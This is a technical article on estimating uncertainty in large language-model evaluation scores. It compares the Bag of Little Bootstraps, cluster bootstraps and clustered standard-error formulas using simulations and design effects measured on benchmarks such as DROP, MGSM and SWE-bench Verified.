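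In the linear regressions, BLB reached a low error at every subset size and did so faster than the ordinary bootstrap. The exception was the heavy-tailed setting mentioned earlier, where every method failed. The m-out-of-n bootstrap failed when b was below n^0.7. Subsampling did worse, failing both at small b and at b = n^0.9.

Surprisingly, 141 points are enough to judge the uncertainty of 100 coefficients. For normally distributed inputs, this is because two errors in the estimated variance nearly cancel. A model with almost as many coefficients as points follows the data too closely, so its residuals are too small, which alone would shrink the estimated variance to about 41/141, or 0.29, of the correct value. But with so few points the coefficients also react more strongly to the residuals, which raises the variance by a factor of about 141/40, or 3.5. The m-out-of-n bootstrap fits the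 model to a new small sample each time, so only the factor of 3.5 applies and its intervals are almost twice as wide as they should be. At b = n^0.7 they are only about 5% too wide. Subsampling has the same problem at small b, and at large b its samples overlap so much that they vary too little. With b = n^0.9, each sample contains 37% of the data, which makes the intervals about 21% too narrow.

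Logistic regression was harder for BLB, which matched the bootstrap only when b was above n^0.6 in the setting with skewed inputs and no squared terms. This is probably because most outcomes there were nearly certain. The sum of the ten inputs has a standard deviation of about 12, so roughly four out of five outcomes had a probability above 95% or below 5%. A subset of 141 points would contain only about 30 that carry much information about the coefficients. A leaderboard could have the same problem if one model wins almost all of its comparisons. As n increased, BLB's error fell to that of the bootstrap for every exponent tested.

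BLB needed one or two subsets at b = n^0.9, but up to 20 when the subsets were small. In one logistic regression with b = n^0.7, three subsets with 50 resamples each were enough.

None of this measures coverage. Five datasets can't distinguish 95% coverage from 80%, and even 1,000 would leave a standard error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated coverage. Kleiner and colleagues measured widths instead to keep the computing time manageable. Width is a good substitute for coverage when the interval is centred on the full-data estimate, since an interval that is 10% too narrow then still has about 92% coverage. But they computed averaged percentile intervals, which can be badly off-centre, so width is a poor substitute here.

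*Distributed Statistical Inference for Massive Data* (2018) reports coverage for BLB on 500 simulated datasets of independent observations, with ten seconds of computing time per method. Coverage was somewhat below 95% for BLB and three competing methods when there were relatively few blocks of data. With 20 blocks, the fewest in the study, the subsampled double bootstrap had low coverage because it completed too few resamples in ten seconds. The time limit, as well as the method, can therefore cause low coverage in such a test.

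### Accuracy for a given computing time

Sengupta and colleagues ran similar regressions with 100,000 points and tracked the error second by second. They wanted a joint confidence region for all the coefficients, so they measured the error in the 95th percentile that sets the region's size, averaged over 20 runs. Given enough time, BLB and their subsampled double bootstrap were about equally accurate. Early on, the double bootstrap was more accurate, and with b = n^0.8, or 10,000 points, even the ordinary bootstrap could beat BLB. This is partly because they counted BLB's error as 100% until it had finished all 100 resamples of its first subset, although a program could report a rough figure well before that.

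Ma and colleagues compared the methods with much larger budgets, and BLB performed best. They simulated linear and logistic regressions with two coefficients, kept b at n^0.7, and picked starting values of s and r at random, such as 14 subsets with 4,089 resamples each or 584 subsets with 68. Using the values from their rule instead reduced BLB's error by 13–36% for about the same computing time. When they also tuned the competing methods, tuned BLB's error was about 45% lower than the double bootstrap's and, in the linear regressions, about a fifth of the m-out-of-n bootstrap's.

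These gains hardly matter for an evaluation score. With 14 × 4,089 resamples, resampling noise changes a standard error by only about 0.3%, so reducing that noise by a third would not change any reported digit.

Tuning helped the double bootstrap more, reducing its error by about 70%, because the rule for that method also sets the subset size, b. For an average, the rule gives many tiny subsets. If computing time is proportional to the number of items processed, 505 subsets of 3,981 items take as long as about 16,000 subsets of 126 items. Switching to the smaller subsets would reduce the typical error in the standard error of the million-item score from 3.1% to about 0.7%. But 126 items are far too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure or to fit a leaderboard.

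### Drawing blocks from a time series

In Kleiner and colleagues' time-series test, ordinary BLB gave 2.2 instead of about 5, and drawing blocks removed most of the error. The series is simple enough to calculate how much blocks should help. Each observation is the sum of five consecutive independent random numbers with variance 1, so its variance is 5. Its covariance with the next observation is 4, and this falls to 3, 2 and 1 for observations two, three and four steps apart. The variance of the average, multiplied by n, is

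5 + 2 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 25,

and its square root is 5. Ordinary BLB keeps only the first term.

To build a resample, the block version starts at a random point in its stretch of the series, moves on to the next observation with probability 0.9, and jumps to a new random point with probability 0.1. The runs are therefore ten observations long on average. Two observations k steps apart stay together with probability 0.9^k, so the expected variance is

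5 + 2 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 2 + 0.656 × 1) = 21.3,

and its square root is 4.6. Small subsets lower this further because a short stretch varies less around its own average than around the true one. The table compares these calculations with the simulation, which averaged ten trials. The last column gives the coverage that a 95% interval would have with the observed value.

| Method | Points per subset | Calculated | Observed | Implied coverage |
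|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BLB | 166 to 2,134 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Block BLB, b = n^0.6 | 166 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 90% |
| Block BLB, b = n^0.7 | 388 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Block BLB, b = n^0.8 | 910 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 93% |
| Block bootstrap | 5,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 93% |

Two of these errors carry over to clustered items. Drawing single items likewise removes the covariances between an author's items. A subset with few independent units, such as one with only eight authors, also gives a standard error that is too low. The drop from 5 to 4.6 doesn't carry over, because it comes from cutting the series at arbitrary points, and drawing whole authors makes no such cuts.

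Cutting a series into blocks can distort the standard error much more when the dependence lasts longer. Sengupta and colleagues simulated series of 100,000 observations, in which each observation was the previous one multiplied by a factor of up to 0.9, plus noise. They then joined blocks of 10, 20 or 50 observations. They estimated medians and regression coefficients, but the effect is easiest to calculate for an average. With a factor of 0.9, the standard error of an average would be 62% of the correct value for blocks of 10 and 90% for blocks of 50. Drawing whole prompts when authors also matter is a similar mistake, because it separates correlated items.

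Their speed comparison gave the same result as for independent data. The double bootstrap usually gave a reasonable estimate within 10 to 15 seconds, while BLB could take much longer to finish one subset. For the shortest blocks in the median test, they extended the time limit to two minutes so that BLB could finish even one subset.

### Few clusters, however many items

A very large item set can still have few clusters. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) simulated regressions with 5 to 30 clusters of 30 observations each. Both the input variable and the error had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5. They generated 1,000 datasets for each number of clusters and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected the true slope. A test rejects the true value exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it, so the table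 gives their results as coverage.

| Clusters | Clusters ignored | Clustered standard error | Cluster bootstrap standard error | Cluster bootstrap-t | Wild cluster bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 90.7% | 90.4% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| 30 | 52.8% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

Cluster-level BLB approximates the fourth column, in which the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. The bootstrap-t divides the error in each resample by that resample's own clustered standard error and uses percentiles of the results in place of 1.96. The wild version keeps every cluster and tests a possible true value. It assumes that value is correct and randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together, to see how far the estimate would fall from the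 value by chance. The analyst repeats the test for many values, and the interval consists of those it doesn't reject.

With ten clusters, the clustered standard error's coverage remained too low even with more observations per cluster, at 86.3% with two, 87.4% with ten and 88.5% with 100. When the clusters were ignored, coverage fell from 89.4% to 32.1% as they grew. Unequal cluster sizes also hurt coverage. When five of the ten clusters had 10 observations and the other five had 50, coverage was 81.7% for the clustered standard error, 86.2% for the cluster bootstrap and 93.9% for the wild bootstrap.

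An average score is an easier case than a regression slope. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are roughly normal, the clustered formula with a multiplier of 1.96 has coverage of about 85% with five clusters, 90% with ten and 93% with 20. Multiplying the squared standard error by G/(G − 1) and taking the multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom (2.26 for ten clusters) raises coverage to 95% under the same assumptions. Cameron and colleagues recommend at least a correction of this kind, although for their slope it raised coverage with ten clusters only from 87% to 92%.

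Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations of language models, with between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval for an average contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short, even with 10,000 resamples. Part of the shortfall comes from true accuracies near 0% or 100%, which the simulations included as often as any others. Bayesian intervals did well, as did the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works better near 0% or 100%. When the questions came in clusters, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula gave correct coverage at these sizes.

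Bowyer and colleagues consider the usual formulas adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But if 20 authors had written the million items, the interval would depend on 20 author averages and would have the same problems as an interval from a small evaluation.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found the same pattern in real grades. It treated the score over a large pool of graded answers as the truth and repeatedly drew small evaluations from the pool. One pool came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. Scores on 100-problem evaluations had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten variants from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent had almost the same width in both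 cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The coverage of a cluster bootstrap over templates fell less, from 98% to 85%.

The other pool came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. With 40 tasks from four repositories, the cluster bootstrap had 82% coverage. Coverage fell to 53% with two repositories. With one, it was zero because every resample contains the same tasks and the interval has no width. No version of BLB could do better in that case, since it would be resampling the same single cluster.

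Qiu estimated the intra-cluster correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same tasks. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect brought coverage to between 93% and 98%, even with a single repository. An evaluation with few authors could use a correlation from an earlier evaluation in the same way. But the correction did not work for every score. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

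### The simulation that is missing

None of these studies measures the coverage of cluster-level BLB on right-or-wrong scores from clusters of unequal size, which a typical large evaluation would have. *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* tests unequal clusters, with 500 simulated datasets per setting and clusters as small as four observations. Coverage for an older type of cluster bootstrap improved as the cluster sizes became more equal. But the study fits mixed models, which include a random effect for each cluster, and doesn't test BLB.

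The missing simulation could work as follows:

1. Draw G authors, with G set to 20, 50, 100 or 500. Each writes 40 prompts on average, with 50 items per prompt. The number of prompts per author is equal in one setting and has a standard deviation of 20 in another. In a third it is heavy-tailed, with the index α of Chiang and colleagues at 1.5.
2. Draw each author's accuracy, a, from a beta distribution with parameters 34.3 and 14.7, which has a mean of 70%. Draw the accuracy for each of the author's prompts from a beta distribution with parameters 11.25a and 11.25(1 − a), and mark each item right with that probability. This produces the correlations of 0.10 within prompts and 0.02 between an author's prompts used in the running example.
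3. On each dataset, compute intervals with item-level BLB, cluster-level BLB, the full cluster bootstrap and the clustered formula. Cluster-level BLB uses g = G^0.7 authors per subset, s = 10 and r = 100, and all intervals are centred on the full-data score.
4. Repeat this for 5,000 datasets per setting, which gives the coverage a standard error of about 0.3 points. Record the average width and the number of misses on each side as well.

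The true score is 70% as long as the model's accuracy on an author's items is unrelated to how many items that author writes. Another version of the simulation should make the most productive authors' items easier. The true score is then the expected number of correct answers per author divided by the expected number of items per author.

A laptop could process all 5,000 simulated datasets in minutes, because an average score needs only two totals per author. With 500 authors, each dataset requires 1,000 weighted sums over 77 authors.

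For equal clusters, cluster-level BLB should have coverage just under 95% with 500 authors. With 20 authors and a multiplier of 1.96, coverage should be between 91% and 92%, compared with 93% for the clustered formula. We can't make such a prediction for moderately unequal clusters, and evaluators would learn the most from that setting. In the heavy-tailed setting, cluster-level BLB should fail, but the theory doesn't predict by how much.

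Another version should have the model answer every item in three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. This would test the standard error that adds a run term to BLB's author term. The coverage of intervals using that standard error has so far only been calculated, at about 94%, assuming roughly normal run effects.

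## Evidence from real evaluations

The running example assumes correlations of 0.10 within prompts and 0.02 between an author's prompts. Based on measurements from real evaluations, 0.10 seems to be at the low end for items that share a passage, problem or rule. Hardly anyone has measured the correlation between items by the same author.

### Questions that share a passage, problem or rule

In 2024, Miller computed the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three evaluations, using both the ordinary and the clustered formula. The clusters are passages in DROP and RACE-H, which are both reading tests, and mathematics problems in MGSM. The last two columns are calculated from his figures. The design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error, and the effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

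| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only a little over a third of its effective sample size. This is partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has three. The questions on a DROP passage also seem to be more alike. With equal clusters, the design effects imply intra-cluster correlations of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.10 for RACE-H. (If cluster sizes vary a lot, the true correlations are lower.)

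*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions, is a more extreme case. Its questions are variants of 116 rules, with about 45 per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between answers on the same rule ranged from 0.872 to 0.914, so the design effect is about 40. These figures imply that the roughly 5,200 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widens the interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Three leading models scored within a point of one another, and the benchmark can't separate them.

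The effect of clustering can also be mild. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, asked four models to propose an experiment for each of 200 groups of related papers. An AI judge compared every pair of proposals within a group, 1,200 comparisons in all, and a form of logistic regression turned the verdicts into ratings. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the four models' intervals by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to design effects of 1.2 to 1.6. Both methods gave the same ranking in all 10,000 resamples. The intervals were about 0.3 wide and the two closest ratings were 0.52 apart, so a correction of this size was unlikely to change the order.

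Evaluators could reuse a measured correlation if it changed little from one model to the next. The narrow range in *DiagnosticIQ* suggests this is sometimes the case. Qiu tested this on the 12 code repositories of SWE-bench Verified, using the results of ten randomly chosen submissions to predict how much scores would vary if an evaluation covered fewer repositories. For two or more repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other submissions, and predictions from three submissions were nearly as accurate as those from ten.

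The formula had to be adjusted for the pool's size, because samples drawn from only 12 repositories vary less than samples drawn from an unlimited supply. Without that adjustment, the predictions were off by 25–35%. Qiu also warns, based on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, that a good fit doesn't prove that shared sources cause the correlation.

### Authors are mostly missing from the data

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) directly discusses author clusters in text classification, where one person may have written several of the texts and the model may do better on some people's writing than on others'. A design effect of 1.5 would widen the interval by about 22%, though that number is only an illustration. These authors also wrote the texts to be classified, not the questions and answer keys of an evaluation.

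Few public datasets identify who wrote each item, which is probably why measurements of author effects are lacking. Repositories are a partial substitute for authors because each has its own maintainers and coding style. But repositories also differ in subject matter, so the author effect within one subject could be much smaller than the differences between repositories.

Language is another high-level grouping that can have a large effect. On XQuAD, the multilingual reading test that Sälevä and colleagues used, the scores of four models varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. Within a language, resampling the questions gave a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, and repeated answers gave 0.4 to 0.8. If the benchmark had a dozen languages, the variation between them would give the average score a standard error of 1.5 to 3.5 points when used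 to estimate performance in other languages. An evaluator who cares only about the languages in the test can leave out this source of error.

### How much scores change between runs

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports one of the longer series of repeated evaluations, with 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench, in which a model uses software tools to carry out 95 tasks. The average score was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points and a range from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of the variation comes from the grading, because an AI judge writes new grading points for every task in each run.

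If the results on different tasks were independent, the standard deviation between runs could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if all the tasks were equally hard. The standard deviation would be 2.4 points if attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. The observed standard deviation was 5.4 points, so something may have affected many tasks in a run at once. This isn't conclusive, because a standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is typically off by about 15%. If the 5.4 figure is accurate, the shared effect has a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points.

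Ratings based on a few contests can vary even more. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same problems from eight programming contests and computed an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each run. MiniMax-M2 was rated 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 29 points of one another. A single run would not have shown which model's rating was more stable.

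Other studies measure how strongly repeated answers to the same item correlate. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the correlation between attempts ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from AI judges on the VerifyBench benchmark. Their correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

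These correlations can be very different when the score is a difference. In a 2026 engineering blog post, the job site Indeed compared answers to MMLU-Pro questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, using five runs at temperature zero. The correlation between runs ranged from about 0 to 0.89. For one model's mathematics results it was 0.02, and five runs narrowed the interval to 46% of its single-run width. For another model it was 0.89, and the interval was still 97% of its single-run width. A short pilot of the actual comparison is therefore a better guide than a correlation from someone else's accuracy scores.

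Some of the largest effects come from choices that apply to every item in a run. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the task instruction away from the text to be classified. On two benchmarks of short texts, this lowered the accuracy of all five models in their main comparison by between 6 and 47 points. On two reasoning benchmarks, accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, by at most 6 points. Each score came from 500 items, so its ordinary standard error was at most about 2 points. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

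Item-level BLB gives a standard error of 0.046 points for the million-item score. That standard error does not include changes like those seen on the reasoning benchmarks, which ranged from −6 to +4 points and would be far larger.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* split the variance of average scores into its sources. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between the three AI judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%. Resampling items therefore captures most of the variance on MMLU, but it misses much of the variance on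 AILuminate if the score is meant to hold for other judges too.

*Brittlebench* (2026) also separates item difficulty from prompt wording, but it has only one run for each combination of item and prompt. Its estimate for prompt wording therefore includes any chance variation in the answers and is an upper bound.

### Which unit researchers resample

Several recent studies resample whole groups of related results. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations mention the words that changed their answers. They inserted words into test examples 20,000 times per dataset, across 9,842 examples in one dataset, 2,194 in another and 999 in the smallest, or about 2, 9 and 20 insertions per example. Because results for the same example are correlated, they resampled the original examples.

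Their study also shows that a very large item set can rest on few independent units. They tested 41 instruction-tuned models with 20 prompt settings each. If every setting used all the changes, that would be about 49 million responses, all based on the same 13,035 examples. The scores include correlations and a measure of how well explanations separate important words from unimportant ones, so the simple formula for an average doesn't apply.

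*MARO* (2026), which evaluates question answering over Korean policy reports, follows Miller's advice to cluster standard errors and compare systems on the same questions. It generates answers three times per configuration to check whether the differences between systems are stable. Indeed recommends resampling questions and keeping each question's answers together. In its simulations with 200 questions and five answers per question, this method gave 95.2% coverage. Also resampling the answers within each question raised coverage to 98.9%, because it counted the random variation in the answers roughly twice.

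Zhou and colleagues used that two-level method, but the double counting has little effect in their data because repeated attempts are very similar. Their intervals were about 2.05 times as wide as those from pooled answers, compared with the 1.99 expected from the design effect. The double counting would explain most of this difference. With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

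Other researchers resample single answers. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini 949 medical exam questions five times each and treated every question–run pair as exchangeable, meaning that the pairs' order and grouping carry no information. When they removed the patient's symptom history, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 38.0% ± 1.4 points. The usual formula gives the same interval width for 949 × 5 = 4,745 independent answers.

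This method assumes that five answers to one question provide as much information as single answers to five questions. That would be true if the model had the same chance of success on every question. If some questions are harder than others, the interval is up to √5 (about 2.2) times too narrow for a claim about new questions. With the correlation of 0.744 from Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, an interval of ±1.4 would become ±2.8.

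If the target is instead the model's average over repeated runs on these 949 questions, the same correlation gives an interval of only ±0.7, so ±1.4 is too wide. The fall of 22 points is much larger than either margin. The choice matters more for small effects, such as the fall to 58.7% after Li and colleagues added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety. Comparing the two prompts question by question, keeping each question's five runs together, would give a better interval for that difference.

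### What item-level BLB would have reported

Item-level BLB reproduces the ordinary standard error, so the measured design effects show how far off its estimate would be on each dataset. The table is based on the assumptions that the interval is centred on the full-data score, that the score is meant to hold for new clusters, and that the clustered standard error is correct.

| Data | Items | Clusters | Design effect | BLB's standard error, as a share of the correct one | Coverage of a 95% interval |
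|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | 90% | 92% |
| Comparisons of research proposals | 1,200 | 200 | 1.2–1.6 | 79–90% | 88–92% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | 53% | 70% |
| Programming problems, five attempts each | 495 | 99 | 4.0 | 50% | 67% |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | 33% | 48% |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | about 5,200 | about 116 | 40 | 16% | 24% |

None of these datasets is large enough to need BLB. As in the running example, the clustering would not show up in subsets of DROP, because with b = n^0.7 each subset would hold about 614 questions, or roughly one per passage.

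Siegel and colleagues' data have no published design effect. If the correlation between changes to the same example were 0.10, item-level BLB standard errors for an average would be about 95%, 74% and 59% of the correct values on their three datasets. The underestimate would be largest on the dataset with the fewest original examples.

For a larger evaluation, the correlations are more useful than the design effects, because design effects also depend on cluster size. If the 50 items on each prompt in the running example were as strongly correlated as the questions on a RACE-H passage, the correct standard error would be 0.11 points. It would be 0.18 points with the correlation from MGSM, 0.24 with that from DROP and 0.31 with that from *DiagnosticIQ*. Item-level BLB would give 0.046 in all four cases. These figures do not account for any correlation between different prompts by the same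 author.

The evaluation's makers could measure that correlation if they had recorded who wrote each item, by comparing the standard error clustered by prompt with the standard error clustered by author. With 500 authors and a within-prompt correlation of 0.10, this comparison could detect a correlation between an author's prompts as small as about 0.0004. A correlation that small would raise the standard error by only about 6%, so the comparison would detect any author effect large enough to matter much.

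## Computing time, cost and cheaper ways to an interval

The cost of an evaluation with a million items includes running the model, grading its answers and computing an interval from the stored scores. BLB reduces only the cost of computing the interval, because it starts from grades that already exist.

Suppose it costs half a cent to generate and grade one answer. The million answers then cost $5,000, and three runs cost $15,000. Computing the clustered standard error of the average takes less than a second on a laptop. Computing time matters only for slow estimators, such as Jordan's large logistic regression.

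### Running only part of the evaluation

Running the model only on the items in the BLB subsets makes the interval five times too narrow if the nominal size stays at 1,000,000. Ten subsets of 3,981 items contain at most 39,810 items, which would cost about $200 to run. A score on that many items has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points even if the items are independent, but BLB would still give 0.046, the standard error of a score on the full million.

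To correct this, the weights in each resample must add up to the number of items the model answered. Each subset then gets 39,810 draws instead of a million, and its weighted scores have a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Drawing a million times is still useful for planning, because it predicts how precise the score would be if the model answered the remaining items too.

Running only some of the items is more attractive when the items are clustered. With the correlations from the running example, most of the error comes from having only 500 authors, so the evaluator can drop most of the items and lose little precision. Running two items on each of the 20,000 prompts costs $200 and gives a standard error of 0.37 points, compared with 0.31 for all million items. The clustered formula, with authors as clusters, still applies to these 40,000 scores.

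The standard error depends heavily on which items are run. Running every item by 20 authors also produces 40,000 answers, but with a standard error of 1.5 points. To measure the uncertainty of a full run, BLB subsets need to include all the items by each sampled author, whereas a partial run should include a few items from every author.

Repeated answers are another way to spend the first budget. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends three or five answers per item if the evaluator can afford them, and otherwise a pilot to see whether repeated answers help. In Miller's example of independent questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the running example, three independent answers to every item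 would triple the first bill and lower the standard error by only about 0.2%, because chance in the answers contributes so little to that error.

### The large timing test

The main evidence for BLB's speed on very large data is an experiment by Kleiner and colleagues. They simulated 16 million data points with 3,000 input variables each, about 150 GB, and fitted a logistic regression. BLB used five subsets of b = n^0.7 (about 110,000) points, with 50 resamples each. It processed the subsets at the same time on separate machines, while the ordinary bootstrap spread each resample over all the machines and processed one resample at a time.

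In the first test, 10 machines had a total of 60 GB of memory, so the data had to stay on disk. BLB produced an accurate result before the bootstrap had finished a single resample. In the second test, 20 machines had a total of 240 GB, enough to hold the whole dataset in memory. The bootstrap ran much faster than in the first test, but it was still much slower than BLB.

BLB was faster partly because it needed less arithmetic than the bootstrap. Its 250 fits involve at most 28 million data points in total. One bootstrap resample contains about 10 million distinct points, so all of BLB's fits together take about as much arithmetic as three resamples. Disk reads slowed the bootstrap further, because fitting the model takes many passes over the data and each pass meant reading it from disk again. BLB read the full dataset only once.

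Kleiner and colleagues ran each method only once because the runs took so long, although they had seen little variation while developing the test. The hardware dates from 2012, and a single large server can now hold 150 GB in memory, so the second test is the better guide. Several bootstrap resamples could also share one copy of the data on such a server, because only their weights differ.

They also tried BLB on seven smaller real datasets. On one with 67,557 records, BLB gave nearly the same interval widths as the bootstrap at every subset size and reached them sooner. Results on the other six were similar. Because the true widths were unknown, these results show only that the two methods agree.

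### Averages don't need BLB

The table shows how many numbers a program must add to get the standard error of the million-item score. Methods that use author totals first need one pass over the million scores to compute those totals.

| Method | Numbers to add up | Accounts for authors |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered formula | 1 million | Yes |
| Cluster-level BLB on author totals, ten subsets of 77 authors, 100 resamples each | 1.1 million | Yes |
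| Bootstrap of author totals, 1,000 resamples | 1.5 million | Yes |
| Item-level BLB, ten subsets of 3,981 items, 100 resamples each | 4 million | No |
| Bootstrap of single items, 1,000 resamples | 632 million | No |

Once the author totals exist, BLB needs about 400,000 fewer additions than an ordinary cluster bootstrap. This saves a fraction of a second but gives a slightly noisier answer. The formula takes less computation than either method.

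Independent Poisson weights are useful when the scores are spread over many machines or are still arriving. An ordinary resample fixes the total number of draws, so the machines have to coordinate. Owen and Eckles point out that this is burdensome for large datasets, and that drawing each weight independently from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 gives almost the same result without coordination. When items are clustered by author, each author gets one weight per resample. If the program generates that weight from the author's ID and the resample number, every machine gets the same weight without communicating. For each resample, the program keeps running totals of the weighted number of right answers and the weighted number of items, and divides the first by the second to get the resampled score. This gives an up-to-date interval at any point during the evaluation, provided the answers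 so far are representative of the rest.

Weights of 0 or 2 with equal probability also work with estimators that can't accept weights, as long as doubling every weight leaves the estimate unchanged. Owen and Eckles note that using these weights amounts to selecting a random half of the data without weighting it.

### Formulas for more complicated scores

Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for averages, though he notes that it is common practice, for example in OpenAI's evals software. Many reported numbers aren't averages, but a lot of these also have formulas for an interval.

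Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Its standard error is approximately the perplexity times the standard error of that average. Other scores can be computed from a few totals. For F1, a measure of classification accuracy, these are the numbers of items with each combination of true and predicted label. For BLEU, a score for machine translation, they are counts of matching word sequences and the lengths of the texts. The Python package evaluatio computes BLEU's counts once and reuses them in every resample, without splitting the texts into words again. When items are clustered by author, an evaluator can add up each author's counts and bootstrap the 500 sets of totals.

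For regressions and leaderboard ratings, the usual formula is the sandwich estimator. The fitted parameters minimise a sum of losses, one per item. Let g_c be the sum of the slopes of the losses in cluster c at the fitted parameters, and H the sum of the second derivatives over all items. The variance of the parameters is then approximately

H⁻¹ × (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + g_G g_Gᵀ) × H⁻¹.

The outer terms measure how far the parameters move when the slopes change, and the middle term measures how much the slopes vary between clusters. For an average, H equals n and g_c equals the R_c of the clustered formula apart from its sign, so the two formulas give the same result. With independent items, every item is its own cluster. The calculation takes one fit and one more pass over the data.

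### What current software does

LMArena, which runs the best-known leaderboard based on votes, has replaced the bootstrap with closed-form intervals. On its platform, which *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena now computes its leaderboards with an open-source package called Arena-Rank, which is more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced. Dropping the bootstrap accounts for only part of that speedup, since LMArena also rewrote the fitting code. The basic example in the package's announcement loads only the names of the two models and the winner of each vote, so the resulting intervals can't account for several votes by the same person.

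The *Scoring Metrics* documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists four methods for clustered data: a clustered standard error, a t interval with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, a Wilson interval with an effective sample size, and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Users have to name the cluster variable themselves, because the standard error that most scorers report by default treats items as independent.

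Another widely used program, lm-evaluation-harness, computes standard errors with the ordinary formula for averages and by bootstrapping for everything else, including perplexity, according to its *Metrics* documentation. Neither method has an option for clusters. The program draws 100,000 resamples by default, so bootstrapping perplexity over a million documents would require about 100 billion additions, while the formula gives the standard error in one pass. For BLEU, the program passes the texts themselves to the scoring tool SacreBLEU, so each resample repeats work that stored counts would avoid.

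*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a small library that reads the output of such programs. The library offers two formulas for right-or-wrong scores, two kinds of bootstrap interval, and a bootstrap over whole clusters. Chandrahas checked the coverage of the bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets, so the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The check could easily miss a shortfall of two or three points.

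None of these four tools lists BLB among its methods. Their developers have had little reason to add it, because most benchmarks have at most tens of thousands of items and most scores are averages.

### The cheap bootstrap

Some estimators are slow and have no convenient formula. One way to reduce the second bill is then to take far fewer resamples. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, shows that even one resample can give a valid interval if the multiplier is large enough. With r resamples, the interval is

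full-data estimate ± t × S,

where S² is the average squared distance between the resampled estimates and the full-data estimate, and t is the 97.5th percentile of a t distribution with r degrees of freedom.

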